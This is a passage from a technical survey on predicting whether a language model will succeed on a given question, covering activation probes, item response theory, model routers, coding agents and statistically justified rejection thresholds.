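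It would be fairer to compare two probes that predict model A's success, one trained on A's own activations and the other on model B's. Both would use the same questions, the same records of A's results and the same method of choosing a layer. Repeating the comparison for B's success and applying the self-advantage formula would cancel out any general superiority of one model's activations. An advantage near zero would mean the probes were relying on information about the question, while a clearly positive one would mean A's activations contained information about A that B's lacked.

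The two models should have similar overall accuracy on the test questions but often fail on different ones, since otherwise a probe would find little that is specific to either model. Some of the questions should come from subjects outside the training records, where the probes in *No Answer Needed* had their largest lead. Even then, two models that have learned from much of the same text will tend to know the same facts, so B's familiarity with the wrestler could stand in for A's. A near-zero advantage would therefore show that the information isn't private to A, but not that B's probe uses only the wording of the question.

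Two existing results cover parts of this comparison. Milios and Pal showed, using a small separate model (the scout), that a probe can be useful without the subject's own activations. Xiao and colleagues compared self-prediction with cross-prediction in both directions and found almost no advantage for self-prediction. Their fine-tuned models could in principle use anything in their activations that a probe could, so probes are also less likely to gain much from reading the subject's own activations, at least on questions like those in MMLU. But they trained and tested on the same benchmark, and fine-tuning may disturb the signals that a probe would read from an unchanged model.

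A successful probe does not show that a model introspects, because the researcher reads the activations directly and the model reports nothing. For introspection, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the model's report be accurate, that it change when the internal state changes, and that the model not simply infer it from its own earlier output. Lindsey tested this by adding the activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a running model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

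Probing a model's activations requires access to its weights, which the companies behind most leading commercial models don't provide. If a small open model's activations predict a closed model's success as well as the closed model's own activations do, an operator can run the open model on each prompt and use it as the predictor. If the closed model's own activations work much better, only its developer can build the best predictor, and outside auditors will have to ask for access or accept less accurate predictions.

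## Assessors compared with item response theory

Questions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for others, so Xiao and colleagues could improve an assessor by adding other models' records. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, relies on the same pattern. Psychologists developed it to compare people who had taken different versions of a test, and exams such as the SAT and the GRE use it. In AI evaluation, the test-takers are AI systems and the items are questions or tasks.

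### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version gives the probability of success as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), as in the ADeLe profile formula. The subject model's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is b. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. (This is not the same as an assessor's discrimination.)

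Suppose a model has ability θ = 1 and every question has discrimination a = 1.5. On a question with difficulty b = 0, the model's chance of success is σ(1.5), or 0.82. On one with b = 2, it is σ(−1.5), or 0.18. At b = 1, where difficulty equals ability, it is 0.5. If a were 0.5, the first two chances would be 0.62 and 0.38, so the result would be weaker evidence of the model's ability.

To estimate these numbers, researchers put the evaluation records in a table with one row per model and one column per question. A program then finds the values that make the recorded results most probable. It doesn't use the wording of the questions or any description of the models.

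The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every question. A three-parameter version adds the chance of a lucky guess. The extra parameters seem to help little with language models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, found that neither richer version predicted better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters well. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports a similar test in which 10% of the results were hidden at random, and the Rasch model predicted them best in three of four categories.

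### What is missing from the records

IRT works well when it has other results for both the model and the question, and only the result for that pairing is missing. Truong and colleagues had results for 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They hid 20% of the results and predicted them with a Rasch model that gave each language model a single ability for all the datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.83, and rose to 0.87 when each language model had a separate ability for each dataset.

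Without any responses to a new question, the standard model cannot estimate the question's difficulty, b, so it has to give a subject model the same chance of success on every new question. Its AUROC for that subject model is 0.5, the same as for a benchmark average. *Beyond Scores* (2026) reports this figure for 41 language models on unseen mathematics questions. *100 instances is all you need* also notes that someone needs the correct answer to grade the earlier responses. An operator with a user's new question has neither the responses nor the answer.

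An assessor avoids both problems by using the question's content. The two approaches compare as follows:

| What is new | Standard item response model | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pairing | Uses the estimated ability and difficulty | Uses the question's content, and possibly other models' results on it |
| The question | Can't rank new questions | Uses the question's content |
| The model | Can rank known questions, but needs some of the model's results to estimate its ability | Needs some of the model's results or a description of it |
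| Both | Has only an overall average | Needs the question's content, and results or a description for the model |

### Computing the difficulty from the text

One can combine the two approaches by training a model to estimate a question's difficulty (b), and perhaps its discrimination (a), from its text. The result is an assessor because it needs no responses to the new question, but its predictions must follow the item response formula.

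Truong and colleagues call their version amortised calibration, because the work of training the difficulty predictor is spread over all later questions. They added a short description of the dataset to each question, used Llama-3-8B to compute an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and fitted a linear map from the embedding to the Rasch difficulty. The AUROC was close to that of a Rasch model with difficulties estimated from responses, on both training and test data.

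The formula greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With 100 subject models and an embedding of 400 numbers for each question, a separate logistic regression for each model would need about 40,000 weights. A Rasch model with a linear difficulty predictor needs about 500 parameters: 400 difficulty weights shared by all the models, and one ability for each model.

A predictor with fewer numbers to estimate should need fewer records. *Learning Compact Representations of LLM Abilities via Item Response Theory* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 112 open models and questions from ten benchmarks. Its predictor, IrtNet, uses the formula σ(α·θ − β), in which the ability θ and the discrimination α are each lists of 232 numbers. After training on 1,000 questions, IrtNet correctly predicted 69.9% of results on new questions, compared with 60.8% for EmbedLLM, an earlier predictor.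 With all 29,673 training questions, the figures were 72.2% and 70.6%.

These gains look less impressive next to a simple baseline. *JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of records and found that always predicting the more common outcome for each benchmark was right 71.1% of the time. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues prepared the records slightly differently, but much of what IrtNet learned from its first 1,000 questions could have been which benchmarks are easy. Some of the gains may also come from IrtNet's more elaborate network for processing questions rather than from the item response formula.

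The formula can also make predictions easier to interpret. In a Rasch model, a builder can check whether a low prediction comes from a weak AI system or a hard question. Predictions are harder to interpret when ability is a list of numbers. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, point out that one can rotate all the ability lists and question lists together without changing any prediction. Each number in a list therefore has no fixed meaning unless the builder ties it to a named skill.

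A third advantage is that a builder can add a new subject model by fitting only that model's ability, leaving the question side of the predictor unchanged. Yao and colleagues did this for ten models they had left out of training. Using 10% of the training questions, they came within half a percentage point of the prediction accuracy they got when they trained all the models together.

### Two models that fail on opposite questions

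The Rasch model can't represent two AI systems with opposite strengths, because it gives the more able system a better chance on every question. A logistic regression that only adds up its inputs has the same limitation. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of success on law questions and a 10% chance on arithmetic, while system B has the reverse. If the two kinds of question are equally common, both systems succeed half the time. The Rasch model's best fit gives them equal abilities and predicts 0.5 for everything, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. An assessor that predicted the true chances would score 0.09.

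The two-parameter model can do somewhat better. It can fit the law questions exactly by giving A the higher ability, but a must then be 0 on the arithmetic questions, which implies that ability has no effect on them. If the fitting program also allows negative values of a, the two-parameter model can fit both kinds of question, with the implication that more able AI models do worse at arithmetic.

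Yao and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model that allowed negative discrimination, and many questions had a discrimination near or below zero. This is evidence against a single ranking of models, though a wrong answer key can also produce a negative value.

Their second argument is weaker. They found that stronger models often miss questions that weaker ones solve, and concluded that no single ranking exists. But IRT allows for this because it predicts probabilities. If one model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 60% chance, and their results are independent, the stronger one will still miss 30% of the questions that the weaker one gets right.

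JE-IRT replaces a subject model's single ability with an ability that depends on the question. It represents each subject model and each question as a vector. The direction of a question's vector represents what the question is about, and its length represents how hard the question is. The model's ability on that question is how far the model's vector extends in the question's direction, and the chance of success is σ(ability − length).

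For example, let A be (3, −1) and B be (−1, 3), and let a law question be (1, 0) and an arithmetic question (0, 1). On the law question, A's ability is 3 and the length is 1, so its chance of answering correctly is σ(2), or 0.88. B's ability is −1, so its chance is σ(−2), or 0.12. On the arithmetic question, the two chances are swapped. JE-IRT predicted results on new questions slightly better than EmbedLLM, which was right 74.1% of the time in Yao and colleagues' tests.

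This flexibility requires the builder to estimate more numbers and to have training records that include the relevant skills. When Yao and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time during training, accuracy on the omitted benchmark fell only a little for some, such as MathQA, but much more for others, including MMLU.

### Comparisons on the same new questions

Shang and colleagues compared hybrids with ordinary assessors on 11 groups of questions from HELM, such as factual knowledge and mathematics. They held out a fifth of each group at a time. One method was a Rasch model with difficulties predicted from text. Another was their own C-MIRT, which gives each model several abilities. The third was a separate logistic regression on text embeddings for each subject model, which is effectively a specific assessor.

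The comparison used two kinds of AUROC. One measures how well a method ranks models on a fixed question, which matters for routing, and the other measures how well it ranks questions for a fixed model, which matters for rejecting inputs.

C-MIRT consistently ranked the models better than the Rasch hybrid did, as expected, because a Rasch model has to rank the models in the same order for every question. Compared with the separate logistic regressions, C-MIRT did better on some groups of questions and worse on others. When ranking questions for a fixed model, C-MIRT was competitive in most groups but not clearly ahead in all of them. So neither approach is clearly better for new questions from a familiar source. The comparison did not include stronger assessors, such as a fine-tuned language model or a random forest that uses demand ratings.

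When Shang and colleagues trained on one group of questions and tested on another, the AUROC for ranking questions fell much closer to 0.5. They report the 90th percentile of each set of AUROCs across subject models, so the typical result was probably worse.

*Beyond Scores* had much better results across benchmarks, with a mean AUROC between 0.77 and 0.81. Its method labels each question with the specific abilities it requires, and these labels work much like demand ratings. However, all three of its benchmarks test mathematics, so training a predictor on one of them already covers most of the skills in the others.

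### Predicting results for coding agents

A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Running an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs $350 to $500 on average, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026). Different leaderboards rarely test the same agents, which makes it hard to combine their records.

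Ge and colleagues dealt with this by splitting an agent's ability into two parts:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

If a language model has an ability of 1.2, its scaffold has an ability of 0.4, and a task has a difficulty of 2, the chance of success is σ(1.2 + 0.4 − 2) = σ(−0.4), or 0.40. A better scaffold, with an ability of 1.0, would raise it to 0.55. Because the same models and scaffolds appear on several leaderboards in different combinations, the formula puts all the results on one scale.

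They first estimated task difficulties from agents' results, then fitted a linear regression to predict those difficulties from either an embedding of each task or a language model's ratings of it, such as how much specialised knowledge it requires. They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro (similar but harder), GSO (making programs faster) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working in a computer terminal). The table shows the AUROCs.

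| What is new | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Hybrid | Standard IRT, all results known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
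| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

(For new tasks, the hybrid uses the embedding and the ratings together. For whole benchmarks, it uses the ratings alone, which did better there. The last column comes from a model fitted to all the results, including the ones it predicts, so no real forecast could be expected to match it.)

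The hybrid predicted well for new pairings on known tasks. The baseline, each task's average success rate among other agents, reached about 0.85 on its own. Other agents' results on a task are evidently more informative than a description of the task. The result doesn't extend to entirely new systems, because the method needs earlier results for both the language model and the scaffold. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding the two abilities together may work less well as developers train models for use with particular scaffolds.

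On new tasks, part of the AUROC comes from telling strong agents from weak ones. A baseline that predicts each agent's average success rate, without using any information about the tasks, reaches 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. For an operator with only one agent, that baseline would give every task the same score, and the hybrid's 0.84 doesn't measure how well it would rank tasks for that agent.

The hybrid also uses information that most operators lack. Its task descriptions draw on the benchmark's reference solution, and its ratings also draw on the tests that check an agent's work. Ge and colleagues intended the method for benchmark designers, who have both of these, unlike someone who wants a new bug fixed. When the language model rated tasks from the problem statement alone, the AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.774 to 0.710 on GSO, but hardly changed on Terminal-Bench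 2.0. An operator could still add information about the code itself, which is available before the agent runs.

### When the model is new

IRT has its clearest advantage when the model is new but other models have already answered the questions. Truong and colleagues estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others, all with known difficulties. The average AUROC was 0.78. Their baseline used the model's average score as the prediction for every question, so its AUROC was necessarily 0.5.

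The new model's 50 answers contributed nothing to the 0.78. For a single subject model, a Rasch model ranks questions only by difficulty, and changing θ raises or lowers every prediction without changing their order. Other models' results were therefore enough to rank the questions, and the new model's answers were needed only to get the probabilities right.

If the question is new too, the predictor needs the question's text and some information about the model. In *IRT-Router*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a written profile of each model, with details such as its developer, release date and main features. Their system converts an embedding of the profile into 25 ability numbers and an embedding of the question into a difficulty and 25 discriminations. They trained it on the results of 20 language models on eight datasets.

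The system was built to route each question to one of 20 models. When set to strongly favor accuracy over cost, it scored 80.7% on new questions for $0.42, while GPT-4o alone scored 77.5% for $12.93. But DeepSeek-Chat, one of the 20 models, averaged 81% on the training questions at a small fraction of GPT-4o's price, so using it for every question would probably have worked about as well as the router.

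Song and colleagues tested their predictor on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model left out of training. On new questions from datasets used in training, the predictor's AUROC was 0.62 and 67% of its predictions were correct. An existing router, RouterBench, had an AUROC of 0.50 and was correct 34% of the time, as it would be if it predicted failure every time. If it did, Haiku answered 66% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right almost as often as Song and colleagues' method.

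Truong and colleagues report a much higher AUROC, 0.82, for what they describe as unseen models and questions. They predicted each model's ability from the amount of computation used to train it:

θ = κ₀ + κ₁ log(training computation)

The two results aren't comparable, though. Truong and colleagues' AUROC covers many models of different strengths, while Song and colleagues' covers only one. Truong and colleagues also fitted this formula with difficulties estimated from other models' responses, so their questions may not have been new in the way an operator's would be. They could find training computation for only 67 of their 172 models, and developers of commercial models often don't disclose it.

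## Predicting for new models, tasks and benchmarks

Truong and colleagues and Song and colleagues both tested their predictors on unseen models and questions, but "unseen" can mean several things. It helps to separate four tests:

| Test | What the assessor can learn from |
|---|---|
| New questions from a known benchmark | The same model's results on other questions in that benchmark |
| A new model on known tasks | Other models' results on those tasks, and perhaps a few of the new model's |
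| A new benchmark for known models | The same models' results on other benchmarks |
| A new model and a new benchmark | Other models' results on other benchmarks, and perhaps a few of the new model's |

The tests usually get harder from top to bottom, but there are exceptions. For example, it can be easier to predict how a new model will do on a question that many other models have answered than to predict results on a new question.

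### What a random split hides

Suppose a builder has 20 models' results on ten benchmarks of 500 questions each, and puts a random 30% of the questions in the test set. All the results for a question go in the same set, so no test question appears in the assessor's training records. But those records still include every model's results on about 350 questions from each benchmark.

A predictor could then ignore the questions and memorise 200 numbers, one success rate for each pairing of model and benchmark. If half of those rates are 90% and half are 10%, its AUROC on the test set will be 0.90. On a new benchmark, it will have no rate to look up and can only guess. Testing on the random split won't reveal this problem, because every test record involves a model and a benchmark that also appear in the training data.

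To test how well an assessor predicts results on a new benchmark, the builder has to leave whole benchmarks out of its training data. Predictions got worse under this test both in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* and in the experiments by Pacchiardi and colleagues.

Testing how well an assessor predicts for a new model requires leaving whole models out of the training data, preferably along with closely related models. If a 7-billion-parameter model is in the test set and its 3-billion and 32-billion versions are in the training set, the test is easier than predicting for a model from a new developer. The most realistic test splits models by release date, so that the assessor trains only on models released before the one it predicts.

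### Describing a new model

The simplest generic assessor gives each subject model its own code or its own set of weights. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) explains why this fails for new models. A common router design estimates the quality of model m on a prompt x as

w_m · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the prompt, and w_m is a list of weights fitted to that model's results. A new model has no w_m. The assessor instead needs a way to turn any model into a list of numbers, so that it can apply what it learned from old models to new ones.

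A model's size and family are the easiest description to obtain, but developers of commercial models often don't publish the size, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. A written description can include more. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trained a router that uses such descriptions, then replaced the three models it had chosen most often, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Qwen3. The router's average score fell from 59.3% to 54.0%. A router trained on the new set of models scored about 60.6%, so the drop wasn't due to weaker replacements. The descriptions were useful, but less so than training on the new models' results.

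A famous model's name can also serve as a description. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, asked GPT-5.5 to predict benchmark scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the real names of models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it didn't. GPT-5.5 may have used what its training data contained about the models' reputations, or memorized some of the scores. A name won't help in this way if the model was released after the predictor was trained.

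A third option is a learned vector, a list of numbers fitted to a model's past results. According to *ICL-Router* (2025), adding a model to EmbedLLM requires retraining. ICL-Router avoids this by running the new model on a small set of questions and giving the results to the router as an input. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) also adds models from a few observations without changing the router. *Federate the Router* (2026) tests each new model on 10% of the prompts and trains a small new component for it, leaving the rest of the router unchanged.

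These methods usually keep only whether each answer was right or wrong, even though the full text has already been generated. In *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN*, Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl (2026) tested whether the text helps. They ran 260 open-weight models on the same questions and held out each organisation's models together. With 400 questions per model, vectors that combined answer text with the other information kept 91% of the predictive skill they had with the full 24,118 questions, while vectors based only on right and wrong results kept 83% of theirs.

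However, the answer text mainly helped to predict model behavior, such as answer length and refusal rate. On tasks related to accuracy and human ratings, JE-IRT, which doesn't use answer text, had a skill score of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the vectors that combined everything. A builder who only wants to predict success therefore has less reason to process the answers.

### The "100 instances" experiment

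*100 instances is all you need* describes each model by its right and wrong answers to a fixed set of reference questions. The researchers used the same two collections of records as in their comparison of input types. One, KindsOfReasoning, is a group of reasoning datasets with results only for OpenAI models. The other, a selection from HELM-Lite, has 4,285 questions and results for 30 models from many developers.

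They built and tested the assessor in these steps:

1. They divided the models. For KindsOfReasoning, they trained on eight models up to GPT-3.5, used two more to choose between methods, and tested on four versions of GPT-4. For HELM-Lite, they used 18 models for training, four for choosing methods, and eight Claude and Llama models for testing.
2. They picked 100 reference questions from the training questions.
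3. For every training model and question, they gave the assessor the model's 100 reference results, as ones and zeros, together with features of the question. The assessor learned to predict whether that model had answered that question correctly.
4. For each test model, they gave the assessor only its 100 reference results and asked for predictions on new questions.

The question features were either an embedding or a list of the question's similarities to the 100 reference questions. The similarities worked better more often. They let an assessor raise its predicted chance of success if the new model solved the reference questions most similar to the current one.

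For comparison, a specific assessor for each test model used that model's results on all the training and validation questions, 26,270 in KindsOfReasoning and 3,000 in HELM-Lite. The paper gives the AUROCs only in charts. When the test questions came from familiar datasets, the specific assessor always did better than the generic one, but usually not by much. The generic assessor nearly always matched or beat two simpler methods, one trained only on the new model's 100 answers and one that pooled the old models' results and ignored the new model.

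The researchers also compared ways of choosing the reference questions. They tried clustering and factor analysis, applying each to the questions' embeddings, the old models' results and item response parameters. Choosing questions at random worked about as well, possibly because there were so few models to learn from. The KindsOfReasoning assessor trained on about 168,000 rows, but these contained only eight different model descriptions. Almost any 100 questions would be enough to tell which of the eight old models the new one most resembled.

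The number 100 isn't precise either. The researchers chose it because the AUROC levelled off around there, but in their appendix the AUROC on the validation questions peaks closer to 30.

They then made the questions unfamiliar too by leaving out groups of datasets, a change that had already weakened the specific assessors. The generic assessor's predictions generally got worse as well, and no method was consistently best. In four of the seven splits, at least one of the two simpler methods beat the generic assessor.

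### Unpredictable models or poor features?

The researchers concluded that language models seem inherently hard to predict, but acknowledged that better features might help. We think weak features are the likelier explanation for much of the drop.

They suggest that the limit may come from randomness in the models' answers. But they ran the models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of this randomness, and any that remained would have made familiar questions harder to predict too. (The comparison isn't perfect, because telling easy datasets from hard ones raises the AUROC on a random split.)

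According to a chart caption, an assessor that used random reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4 on arithmetic when arithmetic was left out of training. The test set had almost 15,000 questions, so this is very unlikely to be bad luck. Reversing the assessor's predictions would have given an AUROC above 0.6. The arithmetic results were therefore related to the features, but in the opposite direction to the one the assessor had learned from other kinds of question.

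The results also depended on the features. Word2Vec vectors often beat OpenAI's embeddings on unfamiliar datasets, and demand ratings later did far better than averaged word vectors on unfamiliar benchmarks, for the same subject models. This suggests that poor predictions were due at least partly to the features rather than to a limit inherent in the subject models.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a similar inference from the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of children and their families. All the predictors scored poorly. The paper argues that this shows only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Similarly, *100 instances is all you need* shows only that assessors using text embeddings and a few older models transferred poorly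 to new kinds of question.

### Predicting scores on 112 tasks

Krumdick and colleagues used WILD to predict a new model's average scores from a small number of its answers. They trained on 55 models and tested on the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits of the models. Each test model answered questions from some tasks, and the predictor estimated its scores on 112 other tasks.

The predictor was an item response model with one general ability and a few more specific ones:

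P(success) = σ(a(θ_general + θ·k − b))

Here k lists how much the question depends on each of the specific abilities in θ. The general ability matters most, since a single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in the records.

After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the model's abilities and chose the question that would most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. With a single ability, the information in an answer is a²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. If a is 1, this is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so a question the model will almost certainly get right is a poor use of money.

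The predicted task scores were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128. Part of this error is sampling noise in the measured scores.

The number of questions is a crude measure of how many tokens an evaluation uses. For GPT-4o, a question from one task about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided the information expected from each question by its expected number of tokens. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Picking the questions that used the fewest tokens worked much less well, because many of them provided little information.

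These are good results for a new model on known tasks, but they don't show how well the method would work on a new benchmark. Although the 112 tasks were new for the test model, the 55 training models had already answered all the questions, and the predictor used difficulties estimated from those answers. The errors are also for whole tasks, not single questions.

The strongest commercial models in the main set are from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, several generations behind those of late 2026. Krumdick and colleagues also chose the test models at random, so the training set often included other versions of the same models.

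### New generations and reasoning settings

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested prediction across generations more strictly. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the scores missing. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they predicted its scores using only the scores of models released before it and a few of its own. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

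The last of these figures makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because it includes the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 errors on scores that had to be predicted. The improvement from one known score to five is less affected. The scores are again for whole benchmarks, so the result supports forecasting a new model's general level but not its success on particular questions.

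Reasoning settings raise a similar problem, because the same model may solve a question at a high setting and fail it at a low one. In a small test, Krumdick and colleagues applied their method to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different reasoning budgets. They used eight tasks to estimate its abilities and eight to check the predictions, and found that the predictions were not significantly less accurate with reasoning turned on. This result is encouraging but covers only one model.

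*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the setting an explicit input. Each record includes an embedding of the question, the model configuration, a token limit, and whether the answer was right, wrong or unfinished at that limit. Separating unfinished answers from wrong ones is useful because a higher limit may turn an unfinished answer into a success but can't fix a wrong answer that the model had already completed. However, the configuration is only an identifier, so a new model would still need its own records.

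### What to do when a new model comes out

No study has tested a full procedure for adding a newly released model to an assessor, but these steps fit the evidence:

1. Fix the prompt, tools and reasoning setting that users will have. Treat each reasoning setting as a separate subject model unless tests show that the same predictions work for several.

2. Run about 100 reference questions that earlier models have also answered. If the aim is only to estimate average scores, 16 well-chosen questions may be enough for a rough answer.

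3. Choose the reference questions at random within each kind of task that matters to the operator. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, got better predictions of benchmark scores by selecting questions that tracked the overall score without duplicating each other. But when the earlier models were weaker than the new one, as they usually are for a leading release, a plain random sample beat nearly all the selection methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also found that a nearly random choice worked best when only a few earlier models had full results. If no earlier model has answered the questions, the operator can select them by their rated demands, as *Scales++* does. It predicted benchmark scores with an error of 2.9% from 0.5% of the questions.

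4. Add harder questions if the new model gets nearly everything right.

5. Grade another 200 or so answers to questions from the operator's own work, and keep them out of the model's description. If the model succeeds on 70% of them, the success rate will have a standard error of about 3 points, and an AUROC near 0.75 will have one of about 0.035. That is enough to notice a serious problem but not a small one. Compare the assessor with the average success rate for each kind of task, since it may add nothing to that.

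6. If the ranking is still good but the probabilities are too high or too low, recalibrate, as Xiao and colleagues did with a small share of a new benchmark's records. If the AUROC has fallen to about the level of the task averages, recalibration won't help, and the builder should retrain with the new model's results included.

7. Keep the graded results that accumulate in use. With about 3,000 of them, a specific assessor becomes a realistic alternative, judging by the experiments on KindsOfReasoning. Repeat the check in step 5 whenever the developer updates the model, the operator changes the reasoning setting, or users start asking a new kind of question.

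## Setting a rejection threshold and keeping it valid

An operator who uses an assessor to reject inputs has to set a threshold for the predicted chance of success and reject inputs that fall below it. They can calculate the threshold from how bad an error is compared with a rejection, or use graded records to choose one that keeps the error rate under a limit. Either kind of threshold can stop working when the users or the AI system change.

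Hendrickx and colleagues survey systems that can decline to answer and group them by how the rejecting component relates to the predictor. The component may use the predictor's output, form part of the predictor, or filter inputs before the predictor runs. They call the last type a separated rejector, and an assessor used for rejection is of this type. They found few separated rejectors for ambiguous inputs, probably because these would have to replicate the predictor's behaviour without access to it. An assessor instead learns about that behaviour from evaluation records.

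### Chow's rule

The rule for setting a threshold from costs goes back to work by Chow in 1970. Let p be the chance of success, cₑ the cost of an error and cᵣ the cost of a rejection, and suppose a correct answer costs nothing. Accepting an input has an expected cost of (1 − p)cₑ, and rejecting it costs cᵣ. The operator should therefore accept when

(1 − p)cₑ < cᵣ, or p > 1 − cᵣ/cₑ

If an error has a loss of 10 and referring the input to a person has a loss of 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Accepting has an expected loss of 0.5 at p = 0.95, which is less than the loss from a referral, and 2 at p = 0.8, which is more.

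Other costs move the threshold. If running the model costs 0.2, accepting is worthwhile only when 0.2 + 10(1 − p) < 1, so the threshold rises to 0.92. If running the model is free but the person makes mistakes on 3% of referrals, a referral costs 1.3 on average and the threshold falls to 0.87.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In the earlier Platt scaling example, a prediction of 0.95 corresponded to a success rate of about 0.80. An operator who trusted the 0.95 would expect to lose 0.5 per input but would lose about 2 on average, twice the cost of a referral. The true chance of success would reach 0.9 only when the uncorrected prediction reached 0.99.

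Predictions that are too low also waste money, but less of it. A needless referral costs at most 1 more than accepting the input, while accepting an input that is certain to fail costs 9 more than referring it.

Language models' own confidence can be badly wrong as a basis for setting a rejection threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

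### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Costs are often hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. Instead of estimating them, the operator can choose a maximum error rate for accepted inputs, and the paper's method searches for a threshold that meets it with high probability.

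Some targets require a lot of rejection however good the assessor is. If a model fails on a share μ of inputs and the target error rate on accepted inputs is α, Kotte shows that even an assessor that rejects only failures must reject at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all inputs. With a failure rate of 24% and a target of 10%, the minimum is 15.6%. A real assessor will also reject some successes, so it will have to reject more.

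The simplest guarantee applies when the operator fixes the threshold in advance, runs the model on n new inputs that pass it, and grades the answers. If the true error rate on such inputs were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So if 59 accepted answers contain no errors, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 answers without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

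If the assessor accepts 30% of inputs, the operator will need about 200 inputs to get 59 accepted ones, but will only have to run and grade those 59.

When there are k errors among the n answers, the upper bound on the error rate is the value of b that solves

Σ (n choose j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing from j = 0 to k

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 5%. It is usually worth grading enough answers to allow for some errors. A model with a true error rate of 2% would get through 59 answers without a mistake only 30% of the time. With 300 answers, the operator can allow up to eight errors, and the same model would pass about 85% of the time.

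### Trying several thresholds

Operators usually want the laxest threshold that meets the target, so they try several. Here are four thresholds on one invented set of graded records, with a target of 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 0 | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 160 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 240 | 7 | 5.4% |
| 0.85 | 320 | 8 | 4.5% |

Testing four thresholds could carry up to a 20% chance of passing at least one that is too lax, because each test has up to a 5% chance of passing such a threshold. The threshold of 0.85 looks best because it accepts the most inputs and its bound is under 5%, but it could have passed by chance.

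The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each must pass at a level of 0.5%, which takes 104 answers without an error instead of 59. With 100 thresholds, it takes 149.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid this correction. Before looking at the outcomes, the operator chooses an order for the thresholds, usually from strict to lax, then tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. In the table, 0.98 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so the operator uses 0.95 and never tests 0.85. The operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The first threshold must accept at least 59 records, though, because with fewer it can't pass even if there are no errors.

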